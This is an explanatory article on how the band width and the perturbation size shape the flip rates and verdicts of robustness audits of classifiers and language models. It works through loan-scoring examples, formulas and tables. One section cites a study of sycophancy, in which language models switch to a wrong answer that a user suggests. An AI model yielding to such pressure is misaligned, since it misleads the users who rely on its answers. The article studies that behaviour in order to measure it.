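# How the width of the borderline band and the size of perturbations change the conclusions of a model robustness audit

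## What an audit of borderline cases measures

A robustness audit tests whether a machine-learning model's decisions stay the same when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. For example, a bank might check whether an applicant would still get a loan after a small correction to her stated income, or a hospital might check whether a patient stays on the high-risk list when the laboratory reports the same result in different units. Many audits concentrate on borderline cases, which the model came close to deciding the other way, and count how many of those decisions change.

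### The parts of the audit, on 1,000 loan applications

Suppose a bank uses a classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes) to give each of 1,000 loan applications a score between 0 and 1, and approves every application that scores 0.5 or more. The margin of an application is its score minus this 0.5 cutoff, so a score of 0.53 has a margin of +0.03 and a score of 0.44 has a margin of −0.06. The auditor picks an edge threshold, τ (tau), and treats every application with a margin between −τ and +τ as borderline. With τ = 0.05, this borderline band covers scores from 0.45 to 0.55, and in this example it contains 100 of the 1,000 applications.

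Next the auditor changes the inputs. In this example the change, or perturbation, moves each applicant's stated income up or down by a random amount of at most 2%, and that 2% is the perturbation size, ε (epsilon). The classifier scores the altered applications. Each score moves a little, by an amount called the score shift, and wherever the decision on the altered input differs from the original decision the auditor counts a flip. Six of the applications might look like this:

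| Application | Score | Margin | In the band? | Score after the change | Score shift | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | +0.41 | no | 0.88 | −0.03 | no |
| 2 | 0.53 | +0.03 | yes | 0.49 | −0.04 | yes |
| 3 | 0.52 | +0.02 | yes | 0.55 | +0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.47 | −0.03 | yes | 0.48 | +0.01 | no |
| 5 | 0.44 | −0.06 | no | 0.51 | +0.07 | yes |
| 6 | 0.12 | −0.38 | no | 0.15 | +0.03 | no |

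A decision flips only when the score moves towards the cutoff and far enough to cross it. Application 3 started closer to the cutoff than application 2, but its decision didn't change because its score moved away from the cutoff. Application 5 started outside the band and still flipped, which takes an unusually large shift.

Suppose the auditor finds 24 flips among the 1,000 applications, 22 of them in the band and 2 outside it. To reach a verdict, the auditor compares a flip rate with a pass mark, which the rate must stay below. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a set of pre-deployment tests for medical and other decision-support models, sets the default pass mark at 5% of all cases, averaged over the perturbations tried, and also allows an "inconclusive" verdict. At 24 in 1,000, or 2.4%, the loan model passes easily.

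### Two flip rates that can disagree

That verdict used the overall flip rate, which is flips as a share of all cases (24 out of 1,000, or 2.4%). The band flip rate is the share of borderline cases that flip (22 out of 100, or 22%). A bank that wants to know how many of its decisions could change because of small errors in the paperwork needs the overall rate. The band rate is more useful to an applicant with a score of 0.52, because the overall rate is averaged mostly over people whose applications were never in doubt.

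Real data show the same contrast. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) estimates how often sampling variation would reverse the approval decision for 880 measured dimensions of manufactured parts, each of which needs a quality index of 1.33 for approval. The median flip rate was 0, but 7.84% of the dimensions had flip rates above 20%, and flips were most frequent close to 1.33. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), Yu, Xie and colleagues tested six language models on French questions after removing apostrophes and accents or adding typing errors. At the heavier of two settings, which altered 5% or 10% of the words depending on the kind of edit, the models' accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. In all six models, the quarter of originally correct answers with the smallest margins had the highest rate of flips to a wrong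 answer.

The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the bank retrains its classifier. Errors in income change the new scores half as much, but the scores cluster nearer the middle, so 300 applications now lie in the band.

| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in the band | 100 | 300 |
| Flips in the band | 22 | 36 |
| Flips outside the band | 2 | 0 |
| Overall flip rate | 2.4% | 3.6% |
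| Band flip rate | 22% | 12% |

The retraining nearly halved the rate at which perturbations change decisions within the borderline band. The overall rate still rose, because the band now contains three times as many applicants as before.

The band rate leaves out every flip that starts outside the band. In a synthetic test set of 2,000 patients, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that 3.6% of scores were within 0.05 of the cutoff, while the strongest random noise they applied flipped 10.1% of decisions. Even if every decision in that band had flipped, nearly two thirds of the flips would have come from outside it.

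### Moving the cutoff, moving the input, running the model again

Audit reports use the word "flip" for changes with different causes. One cause is a change of cutoff. If the bank raises its cutoff from 0.50 to 0.55, every application that scored between those values changes from an approval to a refusal. The inputs stay the same, and the auditor can count these flips from a list of scores without running the model again. The loan audit above instead changed the inputs and kept the cutoff fixed, so an application flipped only if its own score crossed the cutoff.

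Bellibatlu and colleagues measured both how often decisions flip when the inputs change and how often they flip when the cutoff moves, and the second rate was far higher. On a German data set of credit applicants, input changes flipped 0.9% of decisions on average, whereas moving the cutoff across a range from 0.10 to 0.90 reclassified up to 88.5% of applicants. That test set had only 200 people, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but on a set of 19,899 hospital records the corresponding figures were 0.04% and 49.1%. The cutoff range is very wide, and few lenders would consider a cutoff of 0.10. Still, a reader who takes "flip rate" in one sense when the auditor meant the other can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

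Some models give different answers to an identical input. A language model usually draws its answer at random from a probability distribution, so two runs can disagree. Switching off the random draw does not fully solve the problem. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes small numerical differences between graphics processors that changed the chosen answer when two options had nearly equal scores; the researchers therefore kept only questions where the chosen option led by at least 0.10 in probability. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) likewise finds that, when the same model runs at different numerical precision, the margin between the two leading candidates is the main factor in whether the output changes. These accidental changes therefore occur in the same cases that a borderline audit selects. An auditor can measure them by running the unchanged inputs twice. If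 10 of 1,000 decisions change with no perturbation, 24 changes under perturbation are much weaker evidence of the perturbation's effect.

### A changed decision and a wrong decision

A flip shows that the model's decision changed, but judging whether either decision was correct requires a true label. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in use by what researchers compare the new prediction with: the model's old prediction, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the altered input. All three comparisons agree if the old prediction was correct and the perturbation doesn't change the true label. A 2% error in stated income hardly affects whether somebody will repay a loan, but halving the income might, and then a flip could be correct. Comparing the new prediction with the true label of the altered input would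 settle such cases, but as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, researchers usually don't have that label.

Robust error is the share of cases that the model gets wrong under at least one perturbation up to a given size, with "no change" counting as a perturbation of size zero. Suppose the old loan model was wrong about 150 of the 1,000 applicants before any change. Of its 24 flips, 13 turn a right decision into a wrong one and 11 do the reverse, so the model makes 2 fewer right decisions after the perturbation. The robust error includes 163 applicants, because the 13 new mistakes are added to all 150 original ones, even the 11 that the perturbation corrected. The same experiment therefore gives a flip rate of 2.4%, a robust error of 16.3% and an accuracy loss of 0.2 percentage points.

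A model can rarely flip its predictions and still make many errors. For example, a classifier that approved everyone would never flip. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes, such as slight rotation and blur, to test images and found that models for retinal scans made many predictions that were "stable but wrong".

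Auditors often count flips because nobody knows the right answer, and a flip can be counted without a true label. The bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, describe an insurer whose model rejects a customer. If the customer objects, it helps the insurer to show that slightly different inputs would have led to the same decision. The insurer might also send its less robust decisions to a human for a second assessment.

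### Margins for language models

The loan classifier hands the auditor a score. A language model produces text, so the auditor has to construct a margin. For multiple-choice questions, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, read the probabilities of the answer letters at the point where the model is about to write one, and take the difference of their logarithms. If the leading answer A has probability 0.60 and the runner-up B has 0.30, the gap is

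log 0.60 − log 0.30 = log 2 ≈ 0.69.

In experiments by Yao and colleagues, a user suggests a wrong answer, which pushes the model towards it. The model adopts that answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. A model that changes its answers less often may therefore be just as easy to push but have started with larger gaps. To separate these effects, Yao and colleagues compare questions with similar gaps. They also let the models continue writing to check that the letter with the highest probability was the one that appeared, and found that it was in at least 98.5% of cases, except for two untuned models that sometimes wrote no letter.

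Yu and colleagues measure the gap between the two leading answers as a plain difference in probability, which does not rank cases the same way as the log gap. A two-way question split 0.65 to 0.35 has a probability gap of 0.30 and a log gap of 0.62. A four-way question with 0.475 on one answer and 0.175 on each of the others has the same probability gap but a log gap of 1.00. With an edge threshold of 0.8 on the log scale, only the two-way question is borderline, while no threshold on the probability scale can separate the two questions.

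Some commercial models don't give probabilities. In early 2025, *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) named Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as examples. The usual substitute is to ask the same question many times and use the share of samples that give each answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses 20 samples per question. The margin then depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The method is also expensive because K samples need K calls to the model for every case, as *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes.

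The estimate is also coarse. With 20 samples and a true share near one half, its standard error is √(0.25/20), or about 0.11. That is twice the half-width of the loan band, so many cases would fall inside or outside the band by chance. Reducing the error to 0.02 takes 625 samples per case, or 625,000 calls for 1,000 applications. If the auditor treats a single sampled answer as the decision, an application that gets "approve" 55% of the time will get different answers on two identical runs about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495). The majority answer over many samples is a better basis for counting flips.

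### Why auditors look near the cutoff, and what they must choose

A small score change can flip a decision only if the score was already close to the threshold. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026), on slimmed-down neural networks, states that for any tolerance, a flipped case either was already within that tolerance of the threshold or had a score change larger than the tolerance. Kalita and Singh prove a version for models with many classes, in which a flip requires the margin to be at most √2 times the overall size of the change in the scores. Searching the borderline band is therefore efficient. Once the loan auditor has the original scores, rerunning only the 100 borderline applications finds 22 of the 24 flips with a tenth of the work.

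Other kinds of testing also concentrate on borderline cases. Examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, have a checklist for judging a lender's review of its own decisions. One question on it, in *IV. Fair Lending* (2025), is whether the review concentrated on marginal applicants or drew a random sample. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025) explains that software testers try values at the edges of the permitted range because programmers tend to put boundaries in slightly the wrong place. In its example, a login name needs at least 6 characters, and testing only lengths 5 and 6 exposes 8 of 10 ways to miswrite the rule.

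But the software tester has a written specification of where the boundary lies, and the nearest value to 6 is 5. The loan auditor has no such guide to whether a score of 0.44 is borderline, or whether a realistic error in stated income is 2% or 5%. Sometimes the setting supplies a value. If the bank already sends every score between 0.45 and 0.55 to a loan officer, τ should be 0.05, and a measuring instrument may have a known error that can be used for ε. More often, the audit question ("is this model stable enough to lend on?") determines neither τ nor ε, and the auditor has to choose both.

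Bellibatlu and colleagues call their averaged flip rate "a property of the chosen perturbation battery, not a model invariant", and they offer their default pass marks as starting values for users to adjust. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, search for the smallest input change that reverses a decision. This avoids fixing ε in advance, but someone must still decide how many years of age count as much as a thousand dollars of income, and they leave that scaling to the practitioner. Such choices can greatly affect an audit's results. For example, *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a review whenever a small input change moves a person's ranking by 15 percentile points or more. About 40% of perturbations would trigger a review with a threshold of 10 points, and about 8% with a threshold of 20.

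*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows that, for small shifts, the flip rate depends on how densely cases lie at the cutoff and how far their scores move. Suppose the bank in the loan audit requires a band flip rate below 15%. With τ = 0.05, the old model fails, with a rate of 22%. Widening the band to τ = 0.10 takes in about 200 applications and all 24 flips, so the rate falls to 12% and the same model passes. The model also passes if τ stays at 0.05 but the assumed income errors are small enough to halve the score shifts, which leaves about 12 flips among the 100 borderline applications.

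## How the two settings determine the flip rate

Widening the band from τ = 0.05 to τ = 0.10 lowered the old loan model's band flip rate from 22% to 12%, and so did halving the score shifts. In the simplest account of flips, the band flip rate depends only on the ratio of τ to the typical score shift, and both changes double that ratio.

### From one application to the whole band

Take an application with a margin of +0.02. It flips only if the perturbation lowers its score by more than 0.02. If scores are as likely to fall as to rise by any given amount, a fall of more than 0.02 happens half as often as a shift of more than 0.02 in either direction. For a case at distance x from the cutoff, therefore,

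chance of a flip = ½ × P(|Δ| > x),

where |Δ| is the size of the score shift, ignoring its direction. Very close to the cutoff almost any shift is large enough, so the chance is about one half. It drops with distance because fewer shifts reach that far.

Measured flip rates usually have this shape. In the manufacturing data, *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* found that flips became negligible beyond about 0.5 units from the required index of 1.33. *A Calibration-Referenced Protocol for Measuring Decision Stability under Reference Bank Compression* (2026) compared image-inspection models before and after compression and plotted disagreement against distance from the threshold. Disagreement was highest in the nearest group of images in all 36 curves, but in 8 of them it rose at some point as distance increased. Each compressed model had its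 own refitted threshold, so some decisions changed because the threshold moved.

The band flip rate is the average of the flip chance over the band. Suppose that the cases lie evenly across the band and that the size of the shifts does not depend on the margin. With τ = 0.05, a shift of 0.03 towards the cutoff flips any case within 0.03 of it, which is 60% of the band. A shift of 0.08 flips any case in the band, but so would a shift of 0.05. Each shift therefore counts at its own size, up to a maximum of τ:

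band flip rate = E[min(|Δ|, τ)] / (2τ).

Here E stands for the average over cases, and the 2 is there because half of the shifts point away from the cutoff.

The overall flip rate also counts flips from outside the band, so it needs no maximum:

overall flip rate = f × E|Δ|,

where f is the density of cases at the cutoff, meaning the share of all cases per unit of score. In the loan example, 10% of applications lie in a band 0.10 wide, so f = 1, and an average shift of 0.024 gives the 2.4% that the auditor found. The retrained model has 30% of applications in the same band, so f = 3. Its average shift is half as large, 0.012, and the overall rate is 3.6%.

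The overall rate does not depend on the edge threshold, so an auditor who perturbs every case and reports that rate has one fewer arbitrary setting to defend. The density of applicants scoring near 0.5 does not affect the band rate.

If the shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the band formula becomes

band flip rate = 1 − Φ(r) + [φ(0) − φ(r)] / r, with r = τ/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of a value below r. The average size of a normal shift is about 0.8σ, so the old loan model's 0.024 corresponds to σ = 0.03 and r of about 1.7. The formula then gives a band flip rate of 23%, close to the 22 flips among 100 borderline applications.

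### Nine settings for one model

Suppose an auditor tests the same model with three band widths and three perturbation sizes. The perturbations produce normally distributed shifts with σ of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.10. The model passes only if its band flip rate is below 25%.

| | σ = 0.025 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.025 | 32%, fail | 40%, fail | 45%, fail |
| τ = 0.05 | 20%, pass | 32%, fail | 40%, fail |
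| τ = 0.10 | 10%, pass | 20%, pass | 32%, fail |

The model passes in three cells and fails in six. Cells on the same diagonal have the same flip rate because τ and σ double together. The model passes whenever τ is more than about 1.47 times σ, so for any of these perturbation sizes the auditor could make it pass by widening the band or fail by narrowing it. For the same reason, a fixed τ means little unless the reader knows the scale of the scores.

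A wider band also catches more of the flips. The share it catches depends on the same ratio:

| τ/σ | Band flip rate | Share of all flips that start in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 32% | 79% |
| 2 | 20% | 98% |
| 4 | 10% | almost 100% |

With σ = 0.05, an audit that uses a band of τ = 0.025 finds half of the flips, and the model fails. Widening the band to τ = 0.10 finds nearly all of them, but the model passes because the added cases are farther from the cutoff and flip less often, which lowers the flip rate.

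Once the band is wide enough to contain every flip, widening it further adds only decisions that did not flip, which lowers the flip rate. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) ran a small language model on texts one at a time and then in batches of 32, which changes the numerical results very slightly. Of 32,640 next-word decisions, 62 flipped, and all 62 were among the 4.3% of decisions with the smallest gaps between the two leading candidates. The flip rate within that group was about 4.4%. A band with twice as many decisions would contain the same 62 flips and have a flip rate of about 2.2%.

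The figures in both tables assume normal shifts, but the flip rate depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its spread. Suppose a perturbation leaves 90% of scores unchanged and moves the other 10% up or down by 0.158. The standard deviation is still 0.05, but with τ = 0.05 the band flip rate is 5%, compared with 32% for normal shifts. The general formula with min(|Δ|, τ) handles this case correctly, so an auditor who has measured the individual shifts should use them in the formula rather than only their standard deviation.

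### How the size of the input change becomes a score shift

The auditor sets the perturbation size ε. The spread of the resulting score shifts, σ, also depends on the model's local sensitivity, or how steeply the score changes with the input. If income errors of up to 2% produce shifts with σ = 0.03, and the score changes linearly with income, errors of up to 4% should produce σ = 0.06.

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) derives the chance that a case flips when random noise is added to every input feature. For a linear model with two classes and normal noise of standard deviation ε, the standard deviation of the score shifts, σ, is exactly ε times the length of the gradient (the list of slopes, one per feature). The chance of a flip is then 1 − Φ(margin/σ). With many features, this formula holds approximately even if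 the noise isn't normal, because a sum of many small independent effects is close to normal. If a loan audit perturbs only income, the shape of the score-shift distribution depends on the distribution of the income errors.

For a curved model the straight line is an approximation. Han and colleagues compared it with estimates from 10,000 noisy copies of each image and found that its error grew with the amount of noise. The error stayed small over a wider range of noise for models trained with a penalty on steep gradients, which tends to make them straighter. For 50 images, the approximation took 8 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the noisy copies took an hour and 41 minutes. Han and colleagues also found that an image classifier was considerably more robust to noise for frogs than for aeroplanes, so one value of ε can produce different values of σ for different groups of cases.

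The shape of the score function also affects how the two settings determine the flip rate. Many classifiers use an S-shaped logistic function, which is steepest at 0.5, to convert an unbounded internal score into one between 0 and 1. An input change that moves a score of 0.5 by 0.03 moves a score of 0.9 by only about 0.011. Across a band from 0.45 to 0.55, the slope varies by just 1%, so it is reasonable to assume there that shifts don't depend on the margin, but this assumption becomes doubtful for a very wide band. It fits decision trees less well, because their scores don't move until an input crosses one of the tree's dividing values, and then they jump.

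One response is to replace the typical slope with the steepest possible one, L. If no input change of size ε can move the model's raw class scores by more than L × ε, the √2 bound from Kalita and Singh guarantees that no case with a margin above √2 × L × ε can flip. They also show that this guarantee doesn't extend to a useful flip probability, because the obvious formula, 2Lε divided by the margin, falls below 1 only for cases that the guarantee has already cleared. Instead, they measure the shifts on a separate set of unlabelled images and use a high percentile of them as the safe margin. In 84 runs, the share of images that were above this margin and flipped anyway never exceeded the chosen limit. The method doesn't need a value for L, but it assumes that the new images resemble the ones used for the measurement.

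With text, even the unit of ε is unclear, because a word can't be changed by 2%. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, therefore measure how far an edit moves the model's internal representation of the prompt. To a first approximation, an answer's log probability changes by at most that distance times the local gradient. When they altered one to three words or characters in a prompt, typing errors moved the representation furthest, formatting errors less and paraphrases least. The bound limits only the size of the change in log probability, and Liu and Chu warn that a linear approximation may be inaccurate for models this complex. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) likewise found that a language model's output changed more gradually with the amount of shuffling than with the amount of word substitution. Editing 10% of the words therefore corresponds to a different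 σ for each kind of edit.

### A test on 802 altered language models

The largest direct test of the density formula comes from Beatriz Almeida Felicio, in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. She made 802 altered copies of 19 language models by storing their weights with fewer digits, deleting weights or whole layers, adding random noise and other methods. Each copy read the same text as its original. At every position she checked whether the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) had changed. The margin g is the gap in log probability between the two leading tokens, and her formula is

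flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × E|Δg| / 2,

where ρ(0) is the density of margins at zero. This is the formula for the overall flip rate in another notation. A loan's margin can be positive or negative, whereas the gap between first and second place is never negative. Putting both sides of the cutoff onto one side doubles the density, and the division by 2 corrects for that.

The formula has no constant to fit, and it predicted flips well when Almeida Felicio tested it on 42 combinations of model and text collection. The typical ratio of observed to predicted flips ranged from 0.93 on ordinary prose to 1.09 on school mathematics problems. The symmetry assumption also held. Among positions with small margins, the median share of shifts towards the boundary was 50.4%.

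The totals agree even though the formula makes two errors, which partly offset each other. In all 42 combinations, margins were less dense farther from zero, so larger shifts caused fewer flips than the formula implies. The formula also considers only swaps between the top two tokens, which made up a median of 87% of flips, and misses cases where a third token overtook both.

Rounding caused another problem. With the 16-bit numbers that language models commonly use, about 1% of positions had an exact tie for first place, and the estimated density at zero was negative for 50 of 54 combinations, so Almeida Felicio had to recompute the final layer at higher precision. The formula also cannot describe extreme damage. When each weight was reduced to 2 bits, between 94% and 100% of decisions flipped, but symmetric shifts between two options can flip at most 50%.

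She also found a simpler rule, that the flip rate is close to the total variation, which is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. The median ratio was 1.05, but on code the ratio fell to about 0.91 for one model that was new to the study.

These experiments changed the models, not the inputs. Scores cross a cutoff in the same way in both cases, but typing errors or income corrections may not push scores up as often as down. The account is also less accurate for some model changes. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed a smaller model that picks one of several named options. They fitted a straight line from old margins to new ones and used it to predict flip rates on other questions. The predictions were within 1.1 percentage points for rounded weights, but up to 9 points off for deleted layers and other structural cuts.

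Khan and Tiwari's results also show how much the flip rate depends on which cases are tested. Rounding the weights to 4 bits flipped 4.3% of decisions on questions like those in the training data and 21.4% on unfamiliar public test questions. Either a higher density of near-ties or larger shifts would produce such a rise, and the overall flip rate alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

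### When every score moves the same way

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, provide a clear case of shifts that are not symmetric. They asked four models yes-or-no questions about images and added a sentence from Wikipedia that had nothing to do with the picture. The margin is the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". A straight line described the new margins well:

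new margin ≈ a × old margin + b.

In one set-up, LLaVA-1.5 was tested on whether an object appeared in a picture. The irrelevant sentence came after the question and was introduced as a possibly related caption. The fitted values were a = 0.55 and b = −1.05. The new margin is zero where the old one was 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9, so adding the sentence had the same effect as moving the cutoff from 0 to 1.9. A "Yes" with an old margin below 1.9 tends to become a "No", and the line predicts no flips from "No" to "Yes". Overall, 16.5% of answers flipped.

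The slope a pulls every margin towards zero, which never changes a sign on its own. With b = 0, every score could therefore move a long way without any flips, even though a calculation from the average shift would predict many. Only the shifts of cases near the cutoff affect the flip rate, and the formulas work on the assumption that these cases shift much like the rest.

The offset b causes the flips, and it can leave the band flip rate looking normal. Suppose an error in the bank's software lowers every loan score by 0.03. With τ = 0.05 and 50 borderline applications on each side of the cutoff, 30 approvals become refusals and no refusals become approvals. The band flip rate is 30%, the same as random shifts of +0.03 or −0.03 would give, but 60% of the borderline approvals have flipped. If the band had contained 80 approvals and 20 refusals, the rate would have been 48%. When shifts mostly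 go in one direction, τ/σ no longer determines the result, and the auditor needs to count flips in each direction separately.

The flips were just as one-sided in other tests. With the "possibly related" introduction, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 42.0% of its answers on the MME benchmark, and its share of "Yes" answers fell by 41.7 percentage points, so almost every flip must have gone from "Yes" to "No". To check how much of the effect was systematic, Wang and colleagues estimated a and b for LLaVA on some of the questions and reversed the transformation on the rest. This cut LLaVA's flip rate on MME from 30.2% to 12.6%.

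A model's offset, b, changes with the test setup. When the irrelevant text came before the question, LLaVA's b was only −0.04 and 3.7% of answers flipped. In a more realistic test with retrieved passages, b was slightly negative for two models and slightly positive for the other two.

### A good margin and a bad prediction of the shift

The account so far is that cases near the cutoff flip more easily and that local sensitivity converts an input change into a score shift. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the first claim held up much better than the second. They took exam questions that the language model Qwen3-32B answered correctly and reworded each in six ways, for example by adding a red herring. The model got 193 of the 2,394 reworded questions wrong.

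Hu and colleagues first tried to predict these failures with a linear calculation. They measured how much each rewording changed the model's internal state halfway through its layers, multiplied that change by the local slope of the margin, and checked whether the result was enough to cross the boundary. The calculation predicted almost no failures, but 193 occurred. It scored 0.683 at ranking which questions would fail, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original question's margin alone scored 0.869.

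The failure concerns one approximation, made at a single position in the middle layers, and Hu and colleagues do not conclude that slopes are useless in general. Still, rewording a question is a large change for a model, and many language-model audits make changes of this kind. Running the model on the altered inputs and measuring the shifts is safer than calculating them from ε and a slope.

The original margin is not sufficient either, since adding the size of the internal change and how much it grew between two later layers raised the score to 0.953. For Gemma 4 31B, the margin alone scored 0.787 and the three measurements together scored 0.910. On a second set of questions, however, Qwen's margin alone scored 0.956 and the three together only 0.926, although just 15 of the 604 rewordings in that set caused a failure.

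The effect of the shift's size is clearest when the margin is the same. For 92 of the exam questions, some rewordings made Qwen fail and others didn't. Hu and colleagues paired each failure with each success on the same question, so both members of a pair started from the same margin. The internal change grew more in the failing version in 78% of the 625 pairs.

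## Choosing the width of the borderline band

Since the band flip rate depends mainly on the ratio τ/σ, an auditor who is free to choose any τ can often choose the verdict. Auditors usually guard against this by tying τ to something other than the flips: a round number on the score scale, a fixed share of the cases, the measured noise in the score, or the range of cutoffs that users could reasonably adopt.

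### Round numbers and rescaled scores

Bellibatlu and colleagues count the cases within 0.05 of the cutoff and by default allow at most 15% of cases to lie that close. A round number like 0.05 is easy to explain and to fix in advance, but the scale of a score depends partly on incidental details of how developers trained and adjusted the model.

One common adjustment is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw internal score by a constant T before converting it into a probability. A T above 1 draws every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes scores towards 0 and 1. Developers use it to correct overconfident models. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the raw scores that never changes which class comes out on top. This is what it does to the six loan applications from the first example:

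| Application | Original score | Score with T = 2 | Score with T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.761 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.515 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.520 | 0.510 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.470 | 0.485 | 0.440 |
| 5 | 0.440 | 0.470 | 0.382 |
| 6 | 0.120 | 0.270 | 0.018 |
| Number between 0.45 and 0.55 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The rescaling changes only which scores fall inside the band. All six decisions stay the same, and so does every flip, because the scores after the income change go through the same rescaling.

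Rescaling the scores can change the verdict for the full set of 1,000 applications. With T = 2, the band from 0.45 to 0.55 contains every application that scored between about 0.40 and 0.60 before rescaling. This has the same effect as doubling τ, so the band flip rate falls from 22% to 12% and the model meets the 15% pass mark. With T = 0.5, the band shrinks to about 50 applications, and the formula for normal shifts gives a flip rate of 34%.

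Changing the temperature does not change the decisions here because the cutoff is 0.5. With any other cutoff, the auditor has to rescale the cutoff along with the scores to keep the decisions the same. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing every predicted cancer risk by 10. The ranking of patients would not change, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy.

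### A fixed share of the cases

The auditor can instead take the 10% of cases nearest the cutoff, whatever their scores. In the table above, the nearest half consists of applications 2, 3 and 4 in every column. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that a strictly increasing transformation does not change the order of confidence values, so a band based on order (a quantile band) doesn't change either.

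Some rescalings stretch the scores above the cutoff more than those below it, so a refusal can end up nearer the cutoff than an approval that was originally nearer. Taking the 50 nearest approvals and the 50 nearest refusals avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of cases on each side.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows that when there are three or more possible answers, temperature can reverse which of two cases has the more confident top answer, though it expects such swaps to be rare. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) suggests that they are not always negligible. In ten trained networks, changing the temperature altered how well confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions, which depends only on how confidence ranks the predictions. For example, of the two questions from the discussion of language-model margins,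 one is split 0.65 to 0.35 and the other has 0.475 on one answer and 0.175 on each of three others, so both have a probability gap of 0.30. With T = 2 the gaps become 0.154 and 0.139, so the four-way question is closer to a tie. With T = 0.5 they become 0.55 and 0.61, so the two-way question is closer. Temperature does not change how questions rank by their gap in log probability, because it divides every log gap by the same T.

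The main weakness of a fixed share is that the band depends on which other cases are in the test set. If the auditor adds 1,000 applications that score far below the cutoff to the loan data, the nearest 10% grows from 100 cases to 200, and the band flip rate drops from 22% to about 12% without any change to the model. A fixed share also labels some cases as borderline even if every score is far from the cutoff. For both reasons, the auditor should report the value of τ that the share implies.

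Sampling variation and tied scores cause two smaller practical problems. If the auditor sets the band's limits to contain 10% of one batch of 1,000 applications, the share of a new batch that falls inside them will typically differ from 10% by about √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or one percentage point. Some models, especially decision trees, give many cases exactly the same score, so there may be more than one possible set of "the nearest 100".

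### Measured noise in the score

A band based on noise contains the cases whose decisions could plausibly change if the scoring or measurement were repeated. The auditor runs the unchanged inputs several times, or has someone measure the same people again, and sets τ at perhaps twice the standard deviation of the repeated scores. If that standard deviation is 0.02, τ is 0.04. Changing the temperature scales the noise and the margins near the cutoff by almost the same factor, so the band still contains nearly the same cases.

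But the noise has to come from a different source than the perturbation under test. Suppose the auditor sets τ at twice the σ of the income errors. For normal shifts, the band flip rate is then 20% for every model, because τ/σ is always 2. Differences between models show up in the size of the band instead. The band would hold 12% of applications for the old loan model, with σ = 0.03, and 18% for the retrained one, with σ = 0.015. An auditor who uses this rule should therefore compare the sizes of the bands.

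Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, study applicants who misreport their details to get a better decision. They define boundary points as those that some change of at most a given size can flip, which suits their purpose of deciding which examples a lender can safely publish. Using this definition for the borderline band would make a worst-case audit completely circular, and therefore useless, since every case in the band flips by definition.

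### Trading missed errors against human review

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, combine margin and noise in a single number and then choose the threshold by its consequences. They train many versions of a model that are about equally accurate and average their predictions. For each case they compute

consistency = |average prediction − ½| − average change under small perturbations.

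Consistency is the margin minus the typical movement in a case's predictions, so a case with a margin of 0.10 and typical movement of 0.08 gets the same consistency, 0.02, as a case with a margin of 0.02 and no movement. Cases below the consistency threshold go to a human reviewer, so raising the threshold has the same effect as widening the borderline band.

One test used 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. At the lowest threshold, −0.5, unreviewed errors made up about 17.4% of all cases. Raising the threshold to 0.25 reduced them to almost none but sent more cases to review, including many that the models had got right.

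Banerjee and colleagues cap the share of cases sent to reviewers at the ensemble's error rate plus 15 percentage points, then choose the largest threshold that stays within that cap on held-out data. If the ensemble errs on 17.4% of cases, reviewers would see at most about 32% of all cases. With this rule, missed errors were close to 5% of cases across the data sets.

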